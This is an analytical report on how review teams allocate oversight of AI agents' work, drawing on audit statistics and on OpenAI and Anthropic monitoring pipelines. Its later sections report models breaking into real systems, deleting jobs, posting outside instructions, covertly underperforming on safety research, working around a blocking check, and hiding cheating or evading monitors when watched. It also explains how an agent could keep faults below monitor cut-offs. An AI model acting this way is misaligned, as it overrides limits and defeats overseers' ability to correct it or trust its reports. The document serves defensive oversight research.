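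In tests on network intrusions and fraud, this mixture did better than the alternatives, including when the attacker was as well informed as the method assumed. It also did better in nearly all cases when Tong and colleagues relaxed some of their assumptions, such as that the defender knows how many attacks the attacker can carry out. That is encouraging, since a review team won't know this limit for an AI system. But the method needs a list of representative attacks and the alerts each one would set off, so it can't prepare a team for a kind of fault that nobody has thought of.

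Warnings can help the same number of audits prevent more violations. Take an employee who gains 10 from snooping and loses 10 if an audit exposes it, with a 30% chance of an audit. Snooping has an expected payoff of 4, so the employee goes ahead and succeeds 70% of the time. Now suppose the system warns the employee on 60% of attempts, and auditors check half of the attempts that got a warning and none of the others. After a warning, the expected payoff is zero and the employee may as well give up. Only the 40% of attempts without a warning succeed, with no more audits than before.

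*To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that makes this choice for each alert as it arrives. In tests on 10 million real record accesses with more than 26,000 alerts, it gave the auditor a better score than game-theoretic policies without warnings. The score included a penalty for deterring staff who had a legitimate reason to open a record. AI agents might also abandon good work after a warning, and a warning does not deter a system that loses nothing by being caught.

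### The square-root rule

A well-known result about airport screening seems to give a simple formula for combining suspicion with random selection. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, studies how to find one guilty person in a large population when screeners know each person's probability of guilt but keep no record of whom they have checked.

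Let *p*ⱼ be the probability that person *j* is guilty and *q*ⱼ the chance that any given check falls on that person. If *j* is guilty, it takes 1/*q*ⱼ checks on average to find them, so the overall average is

Σ *p*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ.

The chances *q*ⱼ must add up to one. Minimising the average under that condition makes *p*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ² the same for everyone, so *q*ⱼ is proportional to the square root of *p*ⱼ. For example, someone nine times as likely to be guilty as another person should face three times as many checks.

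Checking people in direct proportion to suspicion (*q*ⱼ = *p*ⱼ) makes every term of the sum 1, so the average equals the number of people. Choosing at random with equal chances gives the same average. Press explains that this happens because proportional screening keeps checking the same suspicious but innocent people. Scientific American's *Math against Profiling* instead attributes it to how heavily non-terrorists outnumber terrorists, but the algebra works for a population of any size.

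A small example shows how much depends on the lack of memory. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are each nine times as likely to be guilty as any of the others.

| Method | Average number of checks |
|---|---|
| Equal chances | 1,000 |
| In proportion to suspicion | 1,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of suspicion | 800 |
| Most suspicious first, nobody checked twice | about 300 |

A review team normally knows which items it has read, so it can use the last method for individual items. The square-root rule makes more sense for repeated spot checks of the same agents or kinds of task, when one clean check doesn't rule out a problem. Press also extends the rule to screeners who may fail to recognise the guilty person. If they recognise that person with probability *s*ⱼ on each check, *q*ⱼ should be proportional to the square root of *p*ⱼ/*s*ⱼ. An agent whose faults are four times as hard to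 recognise should therefore get twice as many checks.

However, the rule does not defend against an adaptive adversary, because it treats the probabilities as fixed. An adversary that learns the rule can switch to kinds of work with low probabilities. In the inspection game, the odds of review depend on what the adversary could gain from each kind of item, not on past suspicion.

### Where targeting beat random inspections

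The best field evidence against relying on random selection comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which the state's pollution regulator doubled the inspection rate at 480 plants and left another 480 on the usual schedule. The regulator normally chooses which plants to visit, but it had to assign the extra inspections at random.

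Doubling the number of inspections raised compliance only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose. When it chooses, the regulator visits half of the plants less than once a year and may visit those it expects to be dirtiest ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator and the plants behave. In the model, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experimental result.

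The regulator achieved this even though it had poor information about plants' pollution. Many monitors for AI work probably also have poor information, but a mediocre suspicion score can still be much better than none.

Mild consequences may also explain part of the weak effect. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* estimates that, even after a reading more than five times the legal limit, the regulator took no further action about 70% of the time at any one stage of a case. If *L* is that low, doubling *x* will not change much.

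Gujarat's plants also had fewer ways to adapt than the drivers in Rajasthan or the fish sellers in Chile. A dye works can't quickly pass for a clean textile mill or move its waste to a plant that nobody inspects, so its past pollution is a good guide to its future pollution. Targeting should work similarly well for unintentional errors on a kind of task the model does badly, but much less well for faults that an agent can move to work that nobody reviews.

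### Splitting the review budget

Most teams will face both kinds of fault and will want some of each kind of review. With a catch rate of 70%, the team in the first example catches 8.4 faults a day by reading the 90 highest-scoring of its 1,000 items. Suppose the ten lowest-scoring of those 90 contain 0.5 faulty items on average. If the team instead spends those ten reviews on items drawn at random from the other 920, it will catch about 8.1 faults a day. Moving 11% of its reviews to random selection therefore reduces its catches by about 3%.

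In return, an agent that keeps all its bad work below the cut-off now has a 0.76% chance of being caught on each fault. If it makes one fault a day, the team will first catch one after about 131 days on average, or after about 13 days if it makes ten a day. Moving 30 reviews to random selection instead of ten would shorten the 131 days to about 45. But if the 30 items that lose their reviews include two faulty ones, the team's total would drop to about 7.2 catches a day.

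The first few random reviews sacrifice little because they replace the least useful scored ones, but each additional one displaces a more useful review. A team has a good reason to make the first few even if it expects only honest errors, since they also help it estimate what its monitor misses. How many more it should make depends mainly on whether agents can learn the rule and lower their own scores. Most of the budget should go to reviews chosen by score if low scores are hard to fake, but the team needs more random reviews if agents can fake them easily.

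The team could set each item's chance of random review in proportion to its stakes, as auditors do with invoices. It could also choose at random within the top tier when that tier is too large to read in full.

Ten random reviews a day would rarely be enough to deter an agent. A fault would have a 0.76% chance of being caught, so the reviews work only if the agent loses at least 130 times as much from a caught fault as it gains from an uncaught one. They are also nearly useless for items where a single fault could cause a disaster, because they would miss the fault more than 99% of the time. Fixed tiers are a better safeguard for those items.

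## How can anyone estimate the faults that were never reviewed?

Ten random reviews a day will deter few agents, but they can reveal how many faults a monitor misses. Reviews chosen by score cannot, because they find faults only in items the monitor already flagged. If reviewers counted only those faults, they would calculate the monitor's recall in the first example as 100% instead of 60%.

### Labels only where the monitor looked

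Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, a name from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues that used bail decisions as its main example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have missed the trial or committed another crime, so court records can't show how well a risk score works for detained defendants. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other cases in medical testing, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

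Retraining a monitor on such labels can make its blind spots worse. Suppose a monitor is good at spotting wrong calculations but rarely flags reports that leave out a failed experiment. Reviewers will confirm many wrong calculations and almost no omissions. If the team then treats unreviewed items as sound, dozens of reports with omissions will be labeled as good work, and the retrained monitor will be even less likely to flag similar reports. Leaving unreviewed items out of the training data avoids mislabeling them, but the monitor will still have almost no examples of omissions to learn from.

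Whether statistical corrections can help depends on how items were selected for review. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates when recorded information explains the selection and every item had some chance of being selected. Without those conditions, it can only narrow the answer to a range. A reviewer who picks items on an unrecorded hunch breaks the first condition. A strict cut-off breaks the second, because items below it have no chance of review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when no hidden information influenced the selection.

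Researchers are still developing better methods, including one that Ben-Michael and colleagues demonstrated on a criminal justice case, described in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025). But a review team has a simpler option, which is to read a few low-scoring items at random. A court could not sample cases this way without releasing people from jail.

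### Weighting random reviews

If different items had different chances of review, the team has to weight each fault it finds by the inverse of that chance:

estimated faults = sum of 1/*π*ᵢ over all faults found,

where *π*ᵢ is the chance that the review rule would select item *i*. A fault in an item with a 1 in 150 chance of review counts as 150 faults. The method is correct on average because each faulty item adds 1/*π*ᵢ with probability *π*ᵢ, and so contributes one to the expected total.

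Suppose the team spends 80 reviews a day on the highest-scoring items and ten on random ones, with extra attention to shared code. After 100 days it has these (invented) results:

| Items | Total | Reviewed | Chance of review | Faults found | Weight | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 8,000 | 8,000 | 100% | 805 | 1 | 805 |
| Lower-scoring shared code | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 12 | 5 | 60 |
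| Other lower-scoring items | 90,000 | 600 | 0.67% | 4 | 150 | 600 |
| All | 100,000 | 9,000 | | 821 | | 1,465 |

In the unweighted count, 98% of the faults (805 of 821) appear to be in the highest-scoring items, but the weighted share is 55%.

The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on four faults. With four found, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 1 to 10, so the last group could contain anywhere from about 160 to 1,500 faults. The share of faults in the highest-scoring items could therefore be anywhere from 34% to 78%, which still rules out 98%.

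*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) studied how the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, could combine targeted and random selection of tax returns for audit. It used past random audits to simulate different ways of choosing returns. Picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in a lot of revenue, but a model trained on the audits of those returns gave badly biased estimates of underpayment across all taxpayers. Adding even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias but did not guarantee an unbiased estimate.

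Their own method sorts returns into groups by predicted risk, picks risky groups more often, and draws a return at random within the chosen group. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the weighted estimate is unbiased. Revenue was comparable to that of the other methods. However, the estimate is noisier, because the more often the method selects risky returns, the larger the weight on any underpayment it finds in a low-risk one.

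This kind of estimate also works against an adaptive adversary, as long as the adversary can't predict which items the team will draw. The team sets the chances of selection, so the weights remain correct wherever the adversary places its faults. But the adversary can still make its faults harder for reviewers to notice.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

The figure of 1,465 covers only faults that reviewers would notice. If reviewers catch 70% of faults, the corrected total is 1,465/0.7, or about 2,090.

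Using one catch rate for every group may overstate how well the monitor finds faults. Faults are much rarer among randomly chosen items, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that reviewers will miss a larger share of them there. If reviewers catch 70% of the faults in the highest-scoring items but 50% in the random ones, the estimated total rises to about 2,470 faults, and the share in the highest-scoring items falls from 55% to 47%.

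False alarms cause the opposite error, which the weights magnify. If reviewers wrongly find fault with 1% of sound items, they will report about six false faults in the 600 reviews from the last group. Each counts as 150, so the estimate would include about 900 faults that don't exist. A second person should therefore check every fault found in a random review, which takes little time because there are so few.

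### When random reviews find nothing

A team that finds no faults in its random reviews can still work out how many there might be. If a share *p* of items is faulty, the chance that *n* random reviews all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*.

This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because none of their patients has had a complication. It credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

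If 300 random reviews find no faults, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 1%, or 10,000 faults in a million unreviewed items. If reviewers catch only 70% of faults, the bound rises to 3/(0.7 × 300), or about 14,300 in a million. Lowering it to 100 in a million would take 30,000 random reviews that find no faults if reviewers catch everything, and about 43,000 if they catch 70%. At ten a day, 43,000 reviews would take almost 12 years.

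Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that treating the upper bound as a best guess in later decisions can backfire, even if the aim is to be cautious. Suppose a team finds no faults in 30 reviews of one kind of task, which gives an upper bound of 10%, and 15 faults in 300 reviews of another, an observed rate of 5%. Ranking the tasks by these figures would send reviewers to the one where nobody has found a fault.

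Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the data with prior knowledge. For example, if similar tasks have had fault rates of around 2%, a team could start from that figure and lower it as reviews find no faults. Supposedly neutral starting assumptions are no substitute, because they can give different estimates. After 300 reviews that find no faults, two common ones give average fault rates of 0.33% and 0.17%.

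### Planted faults

A team can also plant faults and count how many the monitor and the reviewers find. Suppose it plants 100 faults among the items the monitor scores, the monitor flags 60 of them, and reviewers catch 42 of those. The monitor's estimated recall is then 60%, and the reviewers' estimated catch rate is 70%. Dividing the 8.4 real faults the team finds each day by 0.6 × 0.7 gives 20, the true daily number. The team has to remove the planted faults before anyone relies on the work.

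Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. *Threat image projection* adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to images of passengers' bags, and records whether the screener reports them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compares about 1.2 million such tests at a European airport with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

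Screeners who found more of the projected images also did better in the covert tests. For each standard deviation higher a screener scored on the projected images, the odds of finding the real item were about 1.5 times as high. But the projected images were easier. Screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the projected ones, so Buser and colleagues caution that someone who detects 90% of projected threats will probably detect fewer than 90% of real ones. Planted faults are therefore better for comparing reviewers, or tracking one team over time, than for estimating how many real faults get through.

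An AI team could badly underestimate how many faults it missed if the faults it planted were too easy to catch. If the monitor flagged 90% of the planted faults and reviewers caught 90% of those, the team would estimate 8.4/0.81, or about ten faults a day, instead of 20.

Some screeners recognise projected images because they look artificial. Buser and colleagues cite a study at another airport where screeners found about a third of the images unrealistic. Screeners also detected a larger share of the images over the four years, but the data can't show whether they got better at the job or became familiar with the pictures. An AI monitor might similarly learn to recognise planted faults by their style. Reusing real faults from random reviews would make the test more realistic but would still leave out the kinds of fault that reviewers never notice.

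Planting faults also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. It makes faults more common, which may keep reviewers alert, so the catch rate could fall if the team stopped planting them. And a reviewer who finds a planted fault may assume the rest of the item is fine. At the airport, screeners had to examine the bag again after the projected image disappeared.

Measuring each person separately takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, but that this rose to 189 in the last half-year, when most screeners scored so highly that they were hard to tell apart. If planted faults made up 3% of the 90 items that the five reviewers together read each day, giving each reviewer 100 tests would take 185 working days. The team could estimate its overall catch rate to within about nine percentage points with 100 tests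 in total, which would take 37 working days.

### Two independent detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then checking how many of a second catch have marks. The same method, *capture-recapture*, can estimate faults if two monitors or reviewers examine the same items separately. If they find *n*₁ and *n*₂ faults, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

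*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

If the second detector found 60% of the faults that the first one found, it presumably found 60% of all the faults. This inference holds only if the detectors are independent. Each row of this table has 100 actual faults, and each detector finds 60 of them.

| How the detectors are related | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 100 |
| Neither can find 30 of the faults | 51 | about 70 |
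| Each is better at different kinds of fault | 24 | 150 |

When the detectors share a blind spot, they agree more often, and the estimate leaves out the 30 faults that neither can find. The team can't tell from the counts alone which row applies. AI models often make the same mistakes, so a team that uses two of them as detectors should treat the estimate as a probable minimum.

People also have to confirm what both monitors flag, which could take more time than the team has. A quicker way to use the method is to have two people read the same random items. If the second reviewer finds ten faults and the first had found seven of them, the first reviewer's catch rate is about 70%. This estimate will also be too high if both reviewers overlook the same kinds of fault.

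### Random tax audits

The IRS has the longest experience with this problem. It began auditing random samples of tax returns in 1964, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Closing the gap* (2007). The current version, the National Research Program, started with returns for 2001. It estimates how much tax people fail to pay and provides the data for a score that helps select returns for ordinary audits. Henderson and colleagues point out that the IRS does not train that score on the results of ordinary audits. This avoids the selective-labels problem.

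Random audits are expensive and burdensome. Laffie's *National Research Program* reports that an earlier programme, which covered about 50,000 individual returns each time, ended amid cost overruns and complaints about intrusiveness. The IRS hoped the replacement would be less burdensome, but selected nearly 90% of the first 46,007 cases for face-to-face audits. These audits check a return almost line by line. By contrast, Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* reports that 85% of the roughly 626,000 individual audits closed in fiscal year 2022 took place by mail, and such audits usually cover only one or a few items. Random audits also fall on many people who have done nothing wrong.

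Cutting back on random audits also has drawbacks. After the old programme stopped, the IRS relied for 14 years on data from 1988 returns, as Bennett recounts in *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program's Reporting Compliance Study*. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the random sample later shrank from about 14,000 returns a year to 4,000. All else equal, that makes the margin of error almost twice as wide. Results are also slow. The IRS published its estimate for 2014–2016 in October 2022, and its projection for 2021 assumed that taxpayers' behaviour had not changed since. AI agents change much faster than taxpayers, so a team that took months to complete its random reviews might be measuring a model it no longer used.

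The IRS now uses AI models to help choose the sample. In 2021 it grouped returns based partly on how much each might reveal about new kinds of noncompliance, and drew 1,500 at random from those groups. It chose another 2,500 whose filers were likely to owe a lot more tax. Every return had some chance of being among the 1,500, so the IRS can still use them to estimate noncompliance in the whole population. GAO found that the agency had adopted this approach without a plan for evaluating it.

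The random audits also miss a lot of underreporting. To correct for this, the IRS compares examiners who check similar items and estimates what the best of them would have found. The correction raises estimated underreporting by individuals from $145 billion a year to $278 billion, so examiners detect only about half of it. For people who run their own businesses, the estimate rises from $34 billion to $80 billion, which implies a catch rate of 43%. A review team's catch rate is also likely to vary between kinds of work.

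Comparing examiners can't reveal what all of them miss. In an IRS pilot, specialists in wealthy taxpayers and the usual examiners independently reviewed returns with more than $30 million in income, and the two groups generally identified different issues. Anything the usual examiners never notice is also missing from the corrected estimate. The correction can also be too high if examiners report problems that aren't real.

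Even a good count of faults may not show how many are deliberate. GAO reports that the IRS lacks the data to separate intentional evasion from honest mistakes. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that fraud causes losses of between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, a wide range even though the United States has run random audits, with interruptions, for six decades.

### One catastrophic act

Sampling can estimate how common a fault is, but it gives almost no information about a single disastrous act. Suppose one of a million items contains such an act, and the team reviews a random 1% with perfect accuracy. The team has a 99% chance of finding nothing and estimating zero such acts, and a 1% chance of finding the act and estimating 100. The average of these estimates over many samples is one, which is correct, but a team that draws only one sample will get either zero or 100.

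Reading every item would find a catastrophic act among them, but would not rule out a later one. By the rule of three, a million clean items are still compatible with about three catastrophic acts in the next million. That bound assumes that future items resemble past ones, but an agent waiting for an opportunity, such as access to a particular system, might do nothing wrong until it gets one.

Planted faults can show whether reviewers would recognise a disaster that somebody has already imagined, but not how likely a disaster is. Preventing disasters still depends on fixed tiers and restricted permissions.

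## How do AI companies allocate review of their agents' work, and what escaped?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how they review their agents' internal work. At each company, AI models read a large part of the agents' records and pass about fifty a week to people. Most of the faults known to have escaped in 2026 were in work that no monitor read or that a monitor read without raising an alarm. Some current models change their behaviour when they expect a check, but neither company has described a model choosing to put bad work where nobody would look.

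### OpenAI's near-complete monitoring

*How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time. The monitor checked 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, with access to everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning. It graded any problem by severity and sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. Over five months, it checked tens of millions of records and sent people about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity.

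That is about 46 alerts a week, from at most one record in 10,000. At 20 minutes each, they would take one person about 15 hours a week to review. The review rule ranks records almost entirely by suspicion, and the severity grade accounts for the stakes. There is hardly any random sampling, because the monitor already reads nearly everything. The unread 0.1% could still amount to tens of thousands of records, and it was not a random sample because it came mainly from custom or local set-ups.

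OpenAI runs several monitors on each record, some of them older models, partly to guard against a model covering for a copy of itself. However, different models often make the same errors.

OpenAI checked the monitor against employees' reports. The monitor had flagged everything that employees had independently reported, as well as other cases. This is a weak test, because employees report only what they happen to notice. If they had reported 20 cases (an invented number) and the monitor had flagged all 20, its recall on that kind of fault would very probably be above 86%, but its recall on faults that employees overlook would still be unknown. The absence of top-severity alerts is also inconclusive, since it could mean that no agent did anything so serious or that the monitor missed it.

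### Anthropic's sampling by type of traffic

Anthropic relies more on sampling. *Alignment Risk Update*, its April 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, gives the share of each kind of internal traffic that Anthropic's two monitors process. One monitor receives only the model's response, including its reasoning, and the other also receives the prompt. Both cover most of the company's users.

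| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Response | 100% |
| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Response | 5% |
| Actions from the most common agent software | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and response | 0.02% |
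| Anything the response-only monitor flags | Prompt and response | 100% |

The sampling rates are roughly higher where the stakes are higher. An agent that edits code or runs commands can do more harm than a chat about wording, so the monitors read more of its traffic. Within each row, they select exchanges at random. Each prompt also contains earlier parts of the record, so a long task has many chances of being read. If an agent takes ten actions, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one of them when it samples each at 25%, and a 2% chance when it samples each at 0.2%.

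Researchers read on the order of 50 records a week, chosen by how suspicious they look. The response-only monitor flagged 1.2% of the traffic it read, and the other monitor flagged about 1%. Even 1% is far too much for people to read, because 5,000 exchanges would be enough to produce 50 flags. A second stage removes common kinds of false alarm, summarises what is left and picks out the most worrying actions for the researchers.

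In April this second stage removed 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the same sampling rates and describes a newer model behind that monitor. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the second stage by then cut false alarms about 185-fold, but also discarded most of the real problems in two of Anthropic's tests. He thinks such losses are probably tolerable if they are close to random, because the second stage will eventually pass on a repeated fault, but a real problem if they follow a pattern.

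Anthropic had tested the second stage in April by planting in a day's traffic five records that staff had made in an exercise by imitating a misbehaving agent. Four of the five reached the end of the pipeline, but with so few records the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. The company also changes the filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall.

The first stage did better in tests, with some exceptions. The response-only monitor flagged 96% of conversations in one set of hidden side tasks, but only 72% of artificial examples of misaligned reasoning. An upgrade to the other monitor raised its detection rate from 70% to 93% on one benchmark. Of seven internal records that Anthropic had picked for reckless behaviour or security risk, the upgraded monitor flagged five and the old one flagged six. A difference of one record means little, but the updated mammography software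 also missed some cancers that the old version had caught.

Random selection affects which records the monitors read in this pipeline, but Anthropic describes no random sample of unflagged records for its researchers to read. The scheme therefore cannot produce the kind of estimate that tax agencies get from random audits. Elsewhere, Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading records from training and from automated behaviour tests. They chose a substantial minority of these records at random, by keyword or by other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. They found few important faults that the scoring models had missed.

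A similar check of ten random records a week from internal traffic would add only a fifth to the researchers' reading and cover 520 records a year. If the readers found no faults and missed none, the fault rate in the sampled traffic would probably be below 0.6%. The sample would have to include the traffic that the monitors now skip. Anthropic excludes some non-coding use from monitoring, and Mowshowitz argues that every output should have at least a small random chance of being read, however harmless it seems. Estimates that weight each fault by its chance of review also require every output to have some chance of being reviewed.

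### Work that no monitor read

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. Anthropic's later assessment covers four incidents across seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence about their surroundings in a biased way, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

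The pipeline in the table did not cover most tests of this kind, although Anthropic kept records of most of them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company wrote that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample afterwards.

OpenAI's disclosure of a similar failure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The search began on July 23, two days after the disclosure, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress. The letter complains that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have found it. In value-of-information terms, the disclosure made the search worth the effort because it gave Anthropic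 much more reason to expect such a fault in records it already held. In its first report on the incidents, Anthropic concedes that it and its partner could both have reviewed them more thoroughly.

The first search also missed some records. It covered about 141,000 in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff found another set of records in which models had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

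Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and this scan flagged 9.2 million records, or 1.9%. Claude read the flagged records, which would have taken people about three million hours at 20 minutes each, or some 1,500 working years. The sweep found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

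This is good evidence that such break-ins were rare, but weaker evidence that there were only four. Even if the four known incidents were a random sample of all incidents, finding all four would be compatible with a recall as low as 47%. Anthropic also knew what it was looking for, and the first scan would have missed any misconduct that left no trace of internet access.

Another case came from a July cybersecurity test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access. A security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that ten of 122 runs led to actions against real targets, most of them by Mythos 5. The institute disclosed this itself, and Anthropic had not yet read the records when it published its August report. This was the main incident behind Anthropic's higher risk rating. The blog states that all the incidents behind that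 rating happened in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. The blog does not discuss the four break-ins, so that rate may not apply to them.

Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents. It has also added a classifier that watches tests as they run. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Intervening during the test suits the stakes better than reading records afterwards, because nobody can undo a break-in at another company.

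Monitoring of ordinary internal work had gaps too. The same blog describes an agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. The company's logging and monitoring did not cover the employee who started the agent or the further agents the agent launched. People found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

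### Faults that monitors read and missed

Wider coverage would not have caught everything. Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that can block an action caught the behaviour reliably. The new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, caught two of the incidents but missed the most serious one, which involved Mythos 5. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

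A monitor that relies on an agent's account of its work can repeat the agent's mistakes, even when the agent isn't trying to mislead. Network logs would have been better evidence here because they record a connection to a real system regardless of what the model believed.

In two other incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitors flagged both, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because Anthropic had designed it to favour the few kinds of misconduct that could lead to a catastrophe. Ranking by stakes worked roughly as the company intended, but researchers did not hear through the pipeline about damage that users plainly did not want.

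People also dismissed correct warnings. Anthropic uses automated checks to find training tasks that reward cheating, and a person must decide whether each flag is correct. By spring 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them. It found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training longer. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated them only after someone had fixed them. A company can stop producing work until its reviewers catch up, though most ways of allocating review treat the amount of work as fixed.

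*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different problem at OpenAI, with a model that works on one task for days. OpenAI's safeguards checked each action separately, so they did not catch the model combining steps that each looked acceptable into a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that checks the whole record and can halt the work until the user has looked at it. The user knows what the task was for, but the stops interrupt them, so OpenAI has been adjusting the system to reduce needless ones.

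In one incident, the model left its closed test environment and posted a new training method on a public website, despite instructions to share results only inside the company. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries in the same contest cited it.

To test the new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. Like Anthropic's replay, the test could include only incidents the company had already found, so a monitor that does well on it may still miss the kinds of fault that escaped notice the first time.

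OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes the hardest case for any review of single items. Staff had seen the GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as work to make models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when they were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as capabilities work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

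A reviewer would also struggle to see the pattern. Out of 100 items with the safety framing, the model leaves 90 unfinished, and it would have left 84 unfinished if its success rate had matched the other framing. Only about one failure in 15 is therefore due to the framing, and it may look just like the other 14. A test needs to compare about 500 items under each framing to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

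A team worried about this kind of fault should set aside some of its review budget for matched comparisons, because the individual items may never look suspicious enough to reach a human reviewer. Monitors could still help if the model's reasoning reveals its reluctance. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. An open refusal would have been far easier to review, and OpenAI accepts that it would arguably have been right for many of the tasks.

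### Do current models adapt to review?

None of these escapes required a model to know what people would check. The break-ins happened in poorly monitored tests because those were the misconfigured ones. In OpenAI's comparison, Astra's effort varied with the stated purpose of the work, and there is no sign that it varied with the chance of review. But the gap in effort grew during training, and OpenAI has not found the exact cause, so the training may have rewarded something that the monitors failed to penalise.

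There is better evidence of adaptation in a narrower sense. When a check blocked one of its actions, OpenAI's long-running model worked around the check and openly wrote that it was doing so. The model learned from the block what the check did not allow. An agent gets no such immediate feedback from a review done after the work is finished, so this behaviour does not show that the model could have avoided such a review.

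Training can also teach a model to tailor its work to a reviewer. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model had apparently picked up the habit from tasks that did mention a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. A model could learn which work gets reviewed in much the same way, without any plan to deceive, and the company training it might not notice.

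Some models behave differently when the prompt indicates that somebody is watching. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 after the break-in, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. In another experiment, which Mowshowitz describes, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat for rewards. It cheated significantly less when the task was presented as a test for cheating. When researchers warned it that they would check, it often tried to hide the cheating or interfere with the monitor. This experiment shows what such training can produce, but Anthropic trained its released models differently.

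OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could evade monitors of its written reasoning in adversarial tests. OpenAI had instructed it to do so in most of these tests, so the result is weak evidence about what the model will do unprompted. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

It does weaken one defence of OpenAI's March scheme. A researcher who worked on the scheme argued that a model would have to plan any evasion in its reasoning, where the monitors would see it. That was reasonable for models whose reasoning was easy to follow, but it is less reliable for Astra. Transformer also reports that Astra mentions being tested much more often than its predecessor did. Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model can detect that it is being tested.

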